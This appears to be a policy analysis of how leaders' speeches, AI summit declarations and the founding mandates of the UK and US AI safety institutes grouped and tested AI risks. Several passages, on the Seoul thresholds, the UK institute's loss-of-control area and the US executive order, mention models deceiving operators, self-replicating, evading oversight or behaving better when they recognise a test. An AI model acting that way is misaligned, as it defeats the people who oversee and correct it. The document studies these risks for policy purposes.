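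Harris grouped the dangers of AI together but proposed separate remedies. Hospitals would get a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI, and technology companies would build tools for identifying AI-made content. The government would set rules for its own use of AI, developers would have to hand over their safety test results, and she wanted Congress to legislate on privacy. The new institute's one task was to write "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Her definition of safety could still have widened that task. If safety covers the full spectrum of AI risks, an AI Safety Institute has a reason to work on bias as well as bioweapons, and civil rights groups can cite her definition if it doesn't.

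### Other lists and other remedies

In September von der Leyen moved straight from the extinction statement to a three-part plan. The first part was the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. She reminded Parliament that she had promised such legislation in her political guidelines, which date from 2019, four years before the statement. The statement therefore can't have been the reason for proposing the law, though it became a reason to finish it. The second part was a global scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change, and the third was to open Europe's supercomputers to start-ups.

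Von der Leyen (2023) was more specific at Bletchley. *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit* calls for every significant incident "caused by errors or misuse of AI" to be reported and followed up. This also applies one remedy to two causes, but the remedy is to learn from what has gone wrong, as airlines do after an accident. Reporting suits a mixed group of risks better than testing in advance, since an investigator can establish the cause afterwards. She argued that because complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested", developers must above all act quickly when problems appear, before or after release.

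Ursula von der Leyen wanted international standards for testing AI models, and independent scientists with enough computing power to evaluate them. She also wanted binding rules, which a European AI Office, then still under negotiation, would enforce on the most advanced models. Sunak had heard the same experts and faced the same companies, but he chose an institute without enforcement powers. Their different attitudes to regulation explain this better than any difference in how they listed the risks.

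Modi said that AI could play "the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". His examples were deepfakes, cyberattacks, stolen data and armed terrorists, and he called for a plan to "prevent misuse of AI". He still proposed testing protocols for "high-risk or frontier AI tools", and asked whether auditors could grade systems red, yellow or green by their capabilities. A leader could therefore support capability tests because of misuse alone, which weakens the idea that governments needed to mention loss of control to want them.

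Yoon's speech fits an explanation based on bundling even less well. He named only two risks, inequality of access and fake news, and tests of frontier models do little to reduce either. He praised Britain and the United States for setting up institutes and said that South Korea's would be "a node of the global network". This suggests that South Korea was joining an existing international effort. The British list of dangers may have mattered when that effort began, but South Korea did not have to repeat it to join.

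### What each speaker gained from a joint list

Nobody recorded how listeners reacted to each line, so any account of what the lists achieved is interpretation. In Sunak's October speech, the likelier threats of weapons, terrorism and crime seem to have strengthened the case for acting on the contested one, loss of control. If he had cited only loss of control, he would have been founding a public body to deal with a danger that he himself called unlikely and disputed. The extinction warning helped to explain why Britain needed a new body when police and security services already dealt with terrorists and fraudsters. Without it, he would still have had a case for testing, though a less urgent one.

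Harris, by contrast, applied the urgency of the word "existential" to harm that AI was already doing to people, and left out the scenario that had done much to make the word famous. Von der Leyen used the same urgency to support a law that was nearly finished.

A more ordinary explanation is that speechwriters included bioweapons to please security officials, bias to please civil rights campaigners, and extinction to please worried scientists. If so, the list doesn't reflect a theory of how the risks are related. Sunak's answer in June is weak evidence against this, because he listed much the same risks in much the same order when replying to a question.

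If experts were as divided in 2023 as they are now, their opinion would not have dictated the order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, asked them to pick the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. None of the six speeches in the table lists the centralisation of power. Britain's technology secretary did warn in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit* that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", but the four themes she then set for the morning's discussions did not include this risk by name.

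### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics thought the dramatic risks were drawing attention away from the others. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were "not constructive". Computer Weekly quoted critics of Sunak's October speech who made much the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on public risk assessment, quotes the *Nature* passage and disputes its reasoning.

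Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of this claim on 10,800 people. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two with only American participants and one split equally between Britain and the United States. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, a second about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the prose consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

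The headlines about catastrophic AI risks modestly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment the rating for those harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the third and largest experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

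In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third experiment, with 4,800 people, and found no significant effect. Their conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction seems right for a single reading of a few headlines, but months of alarming coverage could have a different effect.

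However, the experiments did not test bundling, because each group read about only one kind of risk, while Sunak and Harris put several in the same speech. A test of bundling would need to compare these groups' ratings with those of another group that read about both kinds together.

The results also don't carry over to institutions. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high score, but an institute has to divide a limited number of engineers' time between risks such as bioweapons and bias. Directors, ministers and advisers decide how to divide it, and their priorities can change while the public's stay the same. British ministers disbanded their advisers on public-sector algorithms in 2023 without announcing it, so public concern about biased algorithms could have been steady throughout. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the experiments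 in much the same way, as evidence against the distraction of individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

### Why speeches are weak evidence of influence

Leaders usually announce decisions after making them. Sunak gave his reasons and announced his institute in the same speech, and Harris said that she and Biden "have established" theirs. The order in which a speaker presents danger and remedy therefore doesn't show which the government thought of first. Officials might have wanted a testing body first and looked for the most persuasive dangers afterwards, and the speeches would read the same.

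Anyone who studies only the countries that founded institutes will find leaders who were worried about AI, but cannot tell how many equally worried governments did not found one. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation from the UN meeting of September 2023, includes calls for serious global action from Israel and Britain and a completely dismissive speech from Malta.

Speeches are useful for their particular wording, which can be compared with the institutes' mandates. Harris's "full spectrum" and Sunak's range from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks are distinctive enough to look for there. If a mandate repeats either one but the institute's testers never measure bias, the wording had little effect beyond the mandate.

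## Summit scope papers and agreed declarations

Unlike a prime minister's speech, a joint declaration needs the consent of every government that signs it. Between October 2023 and May 2024, governments agreed on several texts that increasingly grouped misuse with loss of control and moved societal harm into other paragraphs, and eventually under other headings. But leaders named neither misuse nor loss of control in their most direct promises about testing and institutes.

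### The scope paper for Bletchley

In its introduction to the summit, the UK government defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, physical, psychological or economic. This definition would cover a hiring program that rejects women. But the government then asked which harms the most capable models were most likely to cause, and it put only two categories on the agenda: misuse, such as a "bad actor" getting help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control.

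The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other forums. It named the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the Global Partnership on AI, which runs research and practical projects; the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation; and the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries were drafting guidance for developers. It also cited domestic work announced in its white paper on AI regulation.

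The summit's five objectives included little on testing. One listed "evaluating model capabilities" as an example of possible joint research. But the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) dates the objectives to 4 September, more than seven weeks before Sunak announced the institute in his October speech. British officials therefore had model evaluation on their agenda before the speech, although Sunak had been linking misuse and misalignment risks in public since June.

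### Objections to the narrow agenda

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter criticising the summit. The campaign group Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and published extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023).

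The signatories objected that companies had seats at the summit while the workers and communities most affected by AI were largely absent. They also called the agenda "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. As examples of present harms, they cited people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm's decision or get an unfair loan assessment because of their postcode. They argued that dealing with such harms would help prepare for managing future risks. Amnesty International UK, one of the signatories, separately warned against commitments built on "alarmist narratives" and asked for regulation that protects human rights.

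The government had already replied in its scope paper that the narrow focus was "not to minimise the wider societal risks", that other processes were the best place to address them, and that the summit should not duplicate that work. It also pointed to a ministerial meeting with civil society groups and to four preparatory workshops held with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Separately from the summit, the AI Fringe held events in London and across the country to include people and subjects that the official meeting left out.

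The critics' description of the agenda was a little unfair. Half of it was about misuse, and participants in the summit's misuse session concluded that models such as GPT-4 already made attacks slightly easier for unskilled people.

But the government's reply also had a weakness. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts nine countries at Bletchley, including Kenya, Indonesia and Nigeria, that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership. Their absence from those groups was a good reason to hold a new meeting on frontier models, but it also meant they had no seat in three of the four forums to which Britain was referring questions about bias and automation.

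Among the other forums, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights, and the G7 had planned projects on disinformation. Enforceable rules are probably a better remedy than laboratory tests for discrimination by employers or lenders, so leaving bias to the law was defensible. That choice was harder to reconcile with Sunak's promise the same week that the new institute would also examine bias.

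### One list at the G7, two paragraphs at Bletchley

The G7 countries grouped the risks quite differently. They issued their code for developers on 30 October 2023, the date given in the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a single instruction to test systems applies to all of these risks:

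- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- danger to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democracy and human rights, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect an entire city

The G7 code covered all three groups of risk without ranking them. Like Sunak's October speech, it grouped them because testing was a remedy for all of them, but the G7 wanted developers to do the testing. It asked them to combine their own tests with independent external ones, before release and at several other stages. The code was voluntary, and governments promised only to work on ways of monitoring whether developers followed it. In a joint statement, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the code but did not promise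 to test models themselves.

Two days later, all seven G7 governments joined 21 others and the EU in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which separates risks that the code had grouped together. One paragraph covers human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content. The signatories called these issues "critically important", but their main action was to welcome the work of existing forums. The next paragraph covers frontier models and names "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories wrote that the harm could be catastrophic and that understanding it was "especially urgent".

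The seven governments probably did not change their minds about AI in two days. They were writing a checklist for companies at the G7, whereas at Bletchley they were signing a text for a summit whose scope the British hosts had already limited. The division between the two paragraphs closely follows the British scope paper. Disinformation appears in both paragraphs, because the signatories also listed it among the risks that frontier models may amplify.

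The declaration says misuse and control problems both arise because the capabilities of frontier models are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". That explains why either danger might take a government by surprise, but not why either would happen. The preceding sentence describes control problems as "relating to alignment with human intent", which concerns what a system aims at. By naming only capabilities as the cause, the drafters left out the system's aims, the part of the problem that capability evaluations are worst at detecting.

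The signatories gave developers the main responsibility for testing their own systems. Governments agreed to work on evaluation metrics, testing tools and "relevant public sector capability". The declaration does not mention safety institutes or require countries to test models.

### Separate sessions on each risk

Participants discussed the risks in separate sessions on the day they agreed the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries of these sessions that were discussed with the chairs. Britain published the summaries as the summit's host, not as statements of its own policy.

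| Session and chair | Conclusion about the risk | Testing that participants wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse; François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | Current models make attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people, and the risk will grow | Joint work by governments, companies and experts, to add to companies' own safeguards |
| Unpredictable advances; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | New skills will keep surprising developers, and nobody can withdraw an openly released model | Rigorous tests in secure conditions, however large the promised benefits |
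| Loss of control; Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models are "relatively easily controlled", but a future existential threat is possible | Rigorous tests in secure environments, and research on how control could fail |
| Integration into society; Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Existing models already threaten democracy, rights and equality | Continuous evaluation with "societal metrics", in the settings where people use the models |

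All four groups wanted testing, but of different kinds. A secure laboratory is well suited to testing whether a model can help with a bioweapon or copy itself, but poorly suited to studying what happens when a hospital or welfare office relies on a model for a year. An institute that took Schaake's session seriously would have needed different methods and probably different staff.

Summit participants also discussed remedies other than testing. In the session on loss of control, they considered restricting or even pausing some frontier development, and wanted society to identify decisions that it should never hand to an AI system. In the session on society, they gave priority to existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property.

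Although the risks had separate sessions, participants still linked them. Teo's group thought future AI might pose an existential threat if it were "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", which makes misuse one route to the outcome the group was discussing. In a session on national policy, participants listed misuse, loss of control and "wider societal harms" together as risks that governments should address.

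Participants in the session on national policy noted the British and American announcements of the institutes and concluded that "further consideration is needed" about what work they would do. In the session on company policies, others already expected the institutes to supply standard benchmarks. So the announcements came before any international agreement on the institutes' role, and the Bletchley texts could at most have influenced their later work.

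### The leaders' agreement on testing

A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions went further on 2 November. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". The group did not include China, India or Brazil.

The governments again used "potentially harmful capabilities" as the common element, without naming misuse or loss of control. This time they explicitly included capabilities that could cause significant societal harm, a subject the scope paper had left to be addressed elsewhere. They wanted tests before and after release.

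Governments committed to less on testing than the British chair's summary suggested. According to the summary, participants "agreed to state-led testing" of new models before release. In the agreed statement, governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations took place, and planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". A government could meet that commitment by asking a private laboratory to do the testing. Britain was more specific about its own institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024.

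The chair's summary, which Britain wrote alone, also repeats Sunak's distinctive range of risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The joint statement that all the governments agreed to covers a similarly broad range but doesn't use his phrase.

Some participants suggested more demanding measures, which the summary left for later summits. These included presuming certain models dangerous until proven safe, testing models during training as well as afterwards, and setting standards for how often a machine may "fail or surprise", using measurements that others can reproduce. Such standards would have brought governments closer to propensity evaluation than anything they agreed at Bletchley.

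### Severe risks at Seoul

At the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They organised its safety section around thresholds, levels at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. A government might, for example, set a threshold where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. If tests showed that a new model passed that threshold, it would need effective safeguards before release.

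The ministers gave two examples of severe risk, each in its own paragraph. The first was a model's "capability" to help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Because the second example includes "propensity", a threshold for evading oversight has to take account of what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, a distinction Shevlane and colleagues had drawn a year earlier.

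The UK government's press release from the same day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, did not include this distinction. Officials put both examples under "severe risks" and described the second as a "capability" to evade oversight. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that a capability evaluation would be enough to assess both.

A threshold is also easier to set for weapons than for evading oversight. For weapons, testers can compare what novices achieve with and without a model's help. For evading oversight, they would have to decide how many attempts at deception in a thousand runs are too many, then find out whether the model behaved better because it recognised the test. The ministers did not set a number for either risk, but they hoped to have proposals ready for the summit in France the following year.

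The oversight paragraph also groups the two risks in fewer words than any other passage in these texts, citing the need to prevent the "misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems. The ministers gave the capacity for meaningful human oversight as an example of a safeguard. This is well suited to misalignment, since a person watching can stop a system that departs from its orders. It does little against misuse if the person watching is the criminal, so the developer or someone else would have to oversee the system.

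In Seoul, the ministers opened the section by calling for protection against the "full spectrum of AI risks", almost exactly the phrase US Vice-President Harris had used in November. They may have taken the wording from her, but their statement leaves out the four present harms she had used to explain it. They also did not go on to set thresholds for societal harm. The statement lists privacy among its principles for safety, but puts retraining workers and saving energy under innovation, and the digital divide under inclusivity. It never uses the words "bias", "discrimination" or "disinformation".

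The ministers recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. Their criteria for judging a model included its capabilities, propensities, safeguards and foreseeable misuse, and the setting in which people would use it. These criteria are better than Bletchley's because they call for all three kinds of test. The ministers planned for their institutes to share evaluation data and write common testing guidelines, with methods that work across languages and cultures.

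The leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley, had adopted their own text the day before. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they supported efforts "to create or expand AI safety institutes" but referred only to a "broad range of risks". They annexed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which proposes shared evaluations, exchanges of information about models and an international network of institutes. It names no particular danger either. The leaders did not record in either document whether talk of misuse and misalignment had persuaded them to back institutes.

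### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments at Seoul on 21 May. AGORA archives the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which it would consider severe risks intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

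The companies agreed to assess "foreseeable use and misuse" but did not specify which risks they meant, and they mentioned neither misalignment nor loss of control. In its press release, the UK government gave only one example of what the frameworks would measure, misuse by bad actors. In a list of existing good practices, the companies promised research on societal risks, but they did not explicitly commit to stop because of them. They also kept the power to set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

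The clause on outside testing was also weak. Companies would consider results from external evaluators, including their "home governments", "as appropriate". A company's home government was that of the country where it had its headquarters, and none of the 16 companies had its headquarters in Britain. The British institute could still test their models as an independent evaluator or by separate agreement, but not as a home government under this clause. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

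### What governments could agree on

A government can sign a declaration if it can accept every sentence in it, so readers cannot tell from its signature which sentences it asked for, which it merely tolerated, or what it would have put first if it had written the text alone. Britain's own summary of Bletchley records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", but the declaration omits this disagreement.

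The need for agreement also affects which examples appear. Nearly every country represented at Bletchley, though not Israel, had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and Frank expected them to agree on bioweapons fairly easily. The discussion of hacking seemed to concern only non-state actors, although officials in Washington worried a great deal about China. With China attending, a paragraph on state espionage would have started an argument. Bioweapons may be prominent in these texts partly because nobody defends them, and state-backed hacking may be absent because some participants were suspected of it.

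A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the Seoul talks, but it did not sign the ministerial statement. The British press release gives no reason. China may have disliked the passage on evading oversight, the reference to international human rights law, or something unrelated to AI risk.

Hosts have unusual influence over summit declarations because they choose the agenda and usually circulate the first draft. The structure of the Bletchley Declaration reflects Britain's two-risk scope. At Seoul, where South Korea and Britain shared the chair, the three themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity, so societal matters could be placed under a theme other than safety. Other governments may have accepted either structure because they gave up nothing by doing so.

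A consensus text gives officials wording they can cite later. Before November 2023, a civil servant who proposed work on loss of control had to defend the idea as well as the budget. Afterwards, they could point out that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had accepted in writing that problems of control might cause serious harm.

### How the scientific report sorted the risks

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the state of AI, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The British institute hosted its secretariat, but the writers had full control over the content. They warned about the limits of testing but made no policy recommendations.

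The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classed loss of control as a malfunction, along with faulty products and bias. The systemic risks were lost jobs, market concentration, and harm to privacy, copyright and the environment. This scheme is close to the division into misuse, accidents and structure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had discussed in 2019, but it separates misuse from loss of control, which were paired at Bletchley. The experts separated them because a malicious user intends harm, and they grouped loss of control with bias because both can arise without anyone intending harm.

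The interim report handles common causes more carefully than the declaration did. It lists "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that make several risks more likely or more severe, in a separate section, and so acknowledges that risks share causes without treating them as a single subject. Some of these factors are technical, such as developers' poor understanding of how their models work, and others are social, such as competition that rewards a quick release. The report also describes tests of models as "spot checks" that cannot guarantee safety, and a model's effects on society as especially difficult to assess.

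The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), kept the three classes and still covered privacy, copyright and the environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped those three subjects, along with bias. It covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and cited the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks" arise there. For the broader concerns, it pointed to a new United Nations scientific panel, much as the British scope paper had pointed to the OECD and the Council of Europe in 2023.

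This is the clearest case of a summit text shaping later work, because the report cites the declaration by name. The writers may still have decided to narrow the report first and then cited the declaration in support. Bengio gave his own reasons for narrowing it, including that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest. The report also kept a section on jobs, although Britain had excluded mass automation from the summit that commissioned it.

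## Founding mandates of the UK and US institutes

The governments at Bletchley did not specify what safety institutes should do, so Britain and the United States each decided for themselves. Britain set out its institute's job in a single paper on 2 November 2023, the last day of the summit. The American mandate grew over a year, through an executive order, a strategy and a national security memorandum. Both governments named all three groups of risk, but the United States asked for tests of harm to rights and privacy only "as appropriate".

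### The mission to minimise surprise

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) is a policy paper that Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented to Parliament. Because it is not a law, a later government could change the institute's job without legislation. The institute's stated mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unexpected advances in AI. In the foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launch that shocked the United States in 1957.

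Misuse and misalignment are very different risks, but both can take a government by surprise. If nobody knows what the next model can do, a government may be unprepared both for a terrorist who uses it and for a system that evades its operators. The mission of reducing surprise suits societal harms less well. Regulators already knew in 2023 that software could discriminate against job applicants, and better warning of AI progress would have done little for those applicants. The mission is better suited to newer societal effects, such as what happens to people who form close attachments to chatbots.

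Officials gave the institute three functions, including evaluating advanced AI systems and carrying out basic research on AI safety. Their examples of this research included ways to check training data for bias, to stop personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with, and to detect when testers have underestimated a model. None of the examples was about giving a system the aims its developers intend, and the word "misalignment" does not appear in the paper.

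The third function was to exchange information. Competition law and commercial secrecy limit what AI companies can tell each other, so the institute might act as a trusted go-between. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. The government compared these ideas with established practice in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. The reporting system resembles the one von der Leyen proposed at Bletchley.

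The paper also divided up the Frontier AI Taskforce's work. The institute took over only the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work of finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

### Four areas for testing

The government expected the institute's early evaluations to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** skills that malicious people could exploit, including cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and acquiring weapons.
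- **Societal impacts:** psychological effects, lost privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. Some of these tests would take place after release and draw on usage data and incident reports.
- **System safety and security:** how well safeguards withstand attack, and how secure a model's weights are. Testers might attack a complete system or study one safeguard closely.
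- **Loss of control:** the ability to deceive operators, spread copies or adapt when people try to intervene. Testers might also track whether AI can help to build more powerful AI.

Two areas mostly concern misuse, because the main purpose of safeguards is to stop people from using a model to do harm. Manipulation and persuasion reasonably appear under both misuse and societal impacts, since a chatbot can mislead people whether or not someone is using it for propaganda.

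In the paper's main text, officials wrote of "abilities and tendencies" that might lead to loss of control, but in the box that sets out the four priorities, they mentioned only abilities. The omission may be careless editing, but anyone who planned the work from the box would run capability evaluations and no propensity evaluations. The UK government had explained in its October discussion paper that a system needs both the disposition and the capability to reduce human control.

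The four areas also leave out the slower loss of control that the discussion paper describes, where people gradually hand over decisions to AI. At most, it falls under the institute's possible research on "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects" of AI on society.

In her foreword, Donelan also warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, and that it could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", a phrase she had used when she opened the summit. The tests cover neither danger, so the mandate gave the institute no work on either.

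### How societal impacts came back

Societal impacts became one of the institute's four areas, although the UK government had left bias, misinformation and mass automation out of the summit's main focus. Its reason was that existing international and domestic processes could deal with these issues best, which did not rule out work by a domestic body such as the institute. The government had still promised discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety at Bletchley in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release from the week before.

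The people running the summit still put misuse and loss of control first. The "particularly pressing" concerns in the UK government chair's statement were these two and sudden leaps in capability. Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, later named misuse and loss of control in *What does the future of AI look like?* as the two areas of greatest potential risk. The institute's paper gave more space to societal impacts than Clifford, one of the government's leading voices on AI, did.

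Outside pressure may have contributed to the founding paper's broad definition of AI safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, had urged the government to adopt a broad definition that covered matters such as discrimination in screening job applications. The founding paper's definition repeats the one from the summit's scope paper almost word for word and adds "social" to the list of physical, psychological and economic harms.

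Officials also said the societal tests would build on the work of organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit. Ministers had disbanded the Centre's independent advisory board that year. This suggests that the government wanted to keep some of the older work on algorithms and society, but not necessarily the outside scrutiny that had come with it.

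### Wording from the speech and the discussion paper

Several passages in the founding paper closely match texts that the government had published a week earlier.

| Founding paper, 2 November 2023 | Earlier wording |
|---|---|
| "advance the world's knowledge of AI safety" | The same words in Sunak's speech |
| "carefully examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI" | "carefully examine, evaluate, and test new types of AI", in Sunak's speech |
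| "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" | "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", in Sunak's speech |
| "promoting skewed or radical views" | The same words in the discussion paper |
| "contain and magnify biases ingrained in the data they are trained on" | The same words in the discussion paper |
| "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences" | "permanent and catastrophic", in the discussion paper |

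The founding paper shares passages with Sunak's speech at the Royal Society about the institute's purpose and why a government should run it. Its descriptions of the risks share passages with the discussion paper, to which it refers readers for details. Its examples of loss of control, such as deception and autonomous replication, also appear in the discussion paper. Sunak had not gone into that detail in his speech.

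Sunak promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The phrase appears in the UK government's launch press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and in a ministerial written statement published by the UK Parliament, but not in the founding paper. The government gave a more specific list when it set out the institute's tests.

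On the day the founding paper was published, Donelan (2023) reproduced whole paragraphs of it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Donelan gave an additional reason why only governments can test for national security risks, namely that such tests could have "legal ramifications for private actors". For example, a company that checked how well its model could explain a nerve agent might worry about breaking the law. The letter also calls AI "ripe with uncertainty", where the paper has "highly uncertain". The letter seems to be based on another draft of the same text.

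### The powers Britain withheld

The UK government stated that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It would not declare any system safe or give models a pass or fail. Officials warned that tests might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards worked. They hoped for an "early warning system" that would help governments and companies make better decisions.

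The institute could not compel companies to cooperate. Leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government would "seek" the same for the institute. The founding paper set out no remedy if a company refused.

These limits are hard to reconcile with Sunak's speech, in which he told the public that "we will keep you safe" and spoke of ensuring that AI systems are safe before release. An institute that can't call a system safe or delay its release can only help others ensure its safety. The limits are consistent with his refusal, in the same speech, to rush into regulation. That policy probably predates the speech, because the founding paper ties the institute to the approach in the government's earlier white paper on AI regulation.

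### The American definition of a dangerous model

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, three days before the British paper came out. It opens with a long list of dangers, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. It then sets out eight principles, with separate ones for safety, workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. Like Harris two days later, Biden named many risks together but gave them different remedies.

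For the most capable models, the order created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". The term covers a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone must be able to modify it easily so that it does. The order gives three examples of how a model might do this:

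1. It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets.
3. It permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The first two examples mainly concern misuse, while the third adds loss of control. All three are capabilities, so a capability evaluation could in principle determine whether a model meets the definition. The definition doesn't require any sign that a model would deceive people without instructions. It is also unclear whether the third example refers to a model that hides its actions from its developer or a person who uses a model to hide from inspectors.

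A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against misuse, so the definition covers what the model could do at its most dangerous. The public normally uses a more restricted version. The broader definition makes sense for a warning system, since people can sometimes remove or get around safeguards.

The three examples don't include societal harm, but the order's definition of "red-teaming", or attacking a system to find its flaws, does. The flaws it lists include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse, which roughly correspond to the three groups of risk. Biden's officials thus described one method of testing for all three groups, but used only misuse and misalignment to define the models that worried them most.

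### What Biden asked NIST to do

Biden gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 270 days to produce several kinds of guidance. It had to extend its existing framework for managing AI risks and its guidance on secure software to cover generative AI. It had to start work on benchmarks for judging dangerous capabilities, especially in areas such as hacking and biology. It also had to write guidelines that would let developers do their own red-teaming, and help provide places where researchers could test AI safely.

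None of these tasks required NIST itself to test a company's model. Other departments had related jobs. Biden told the Department of Energy, for example, to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats.

The order also created some compulsory powers, but gave them to the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. Companies developing or intending to develop dual-use foundation models would have to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their red-teaming results. Until NIST had written its guidelines, those results had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and "self-replication or propagation".

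Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if its data was mainly biological sequences. Officials could check these figures without knowing what a model could do, which made them practical but crude. The department's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* describes the plan as a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures; the institute worked on the voluntary measures.

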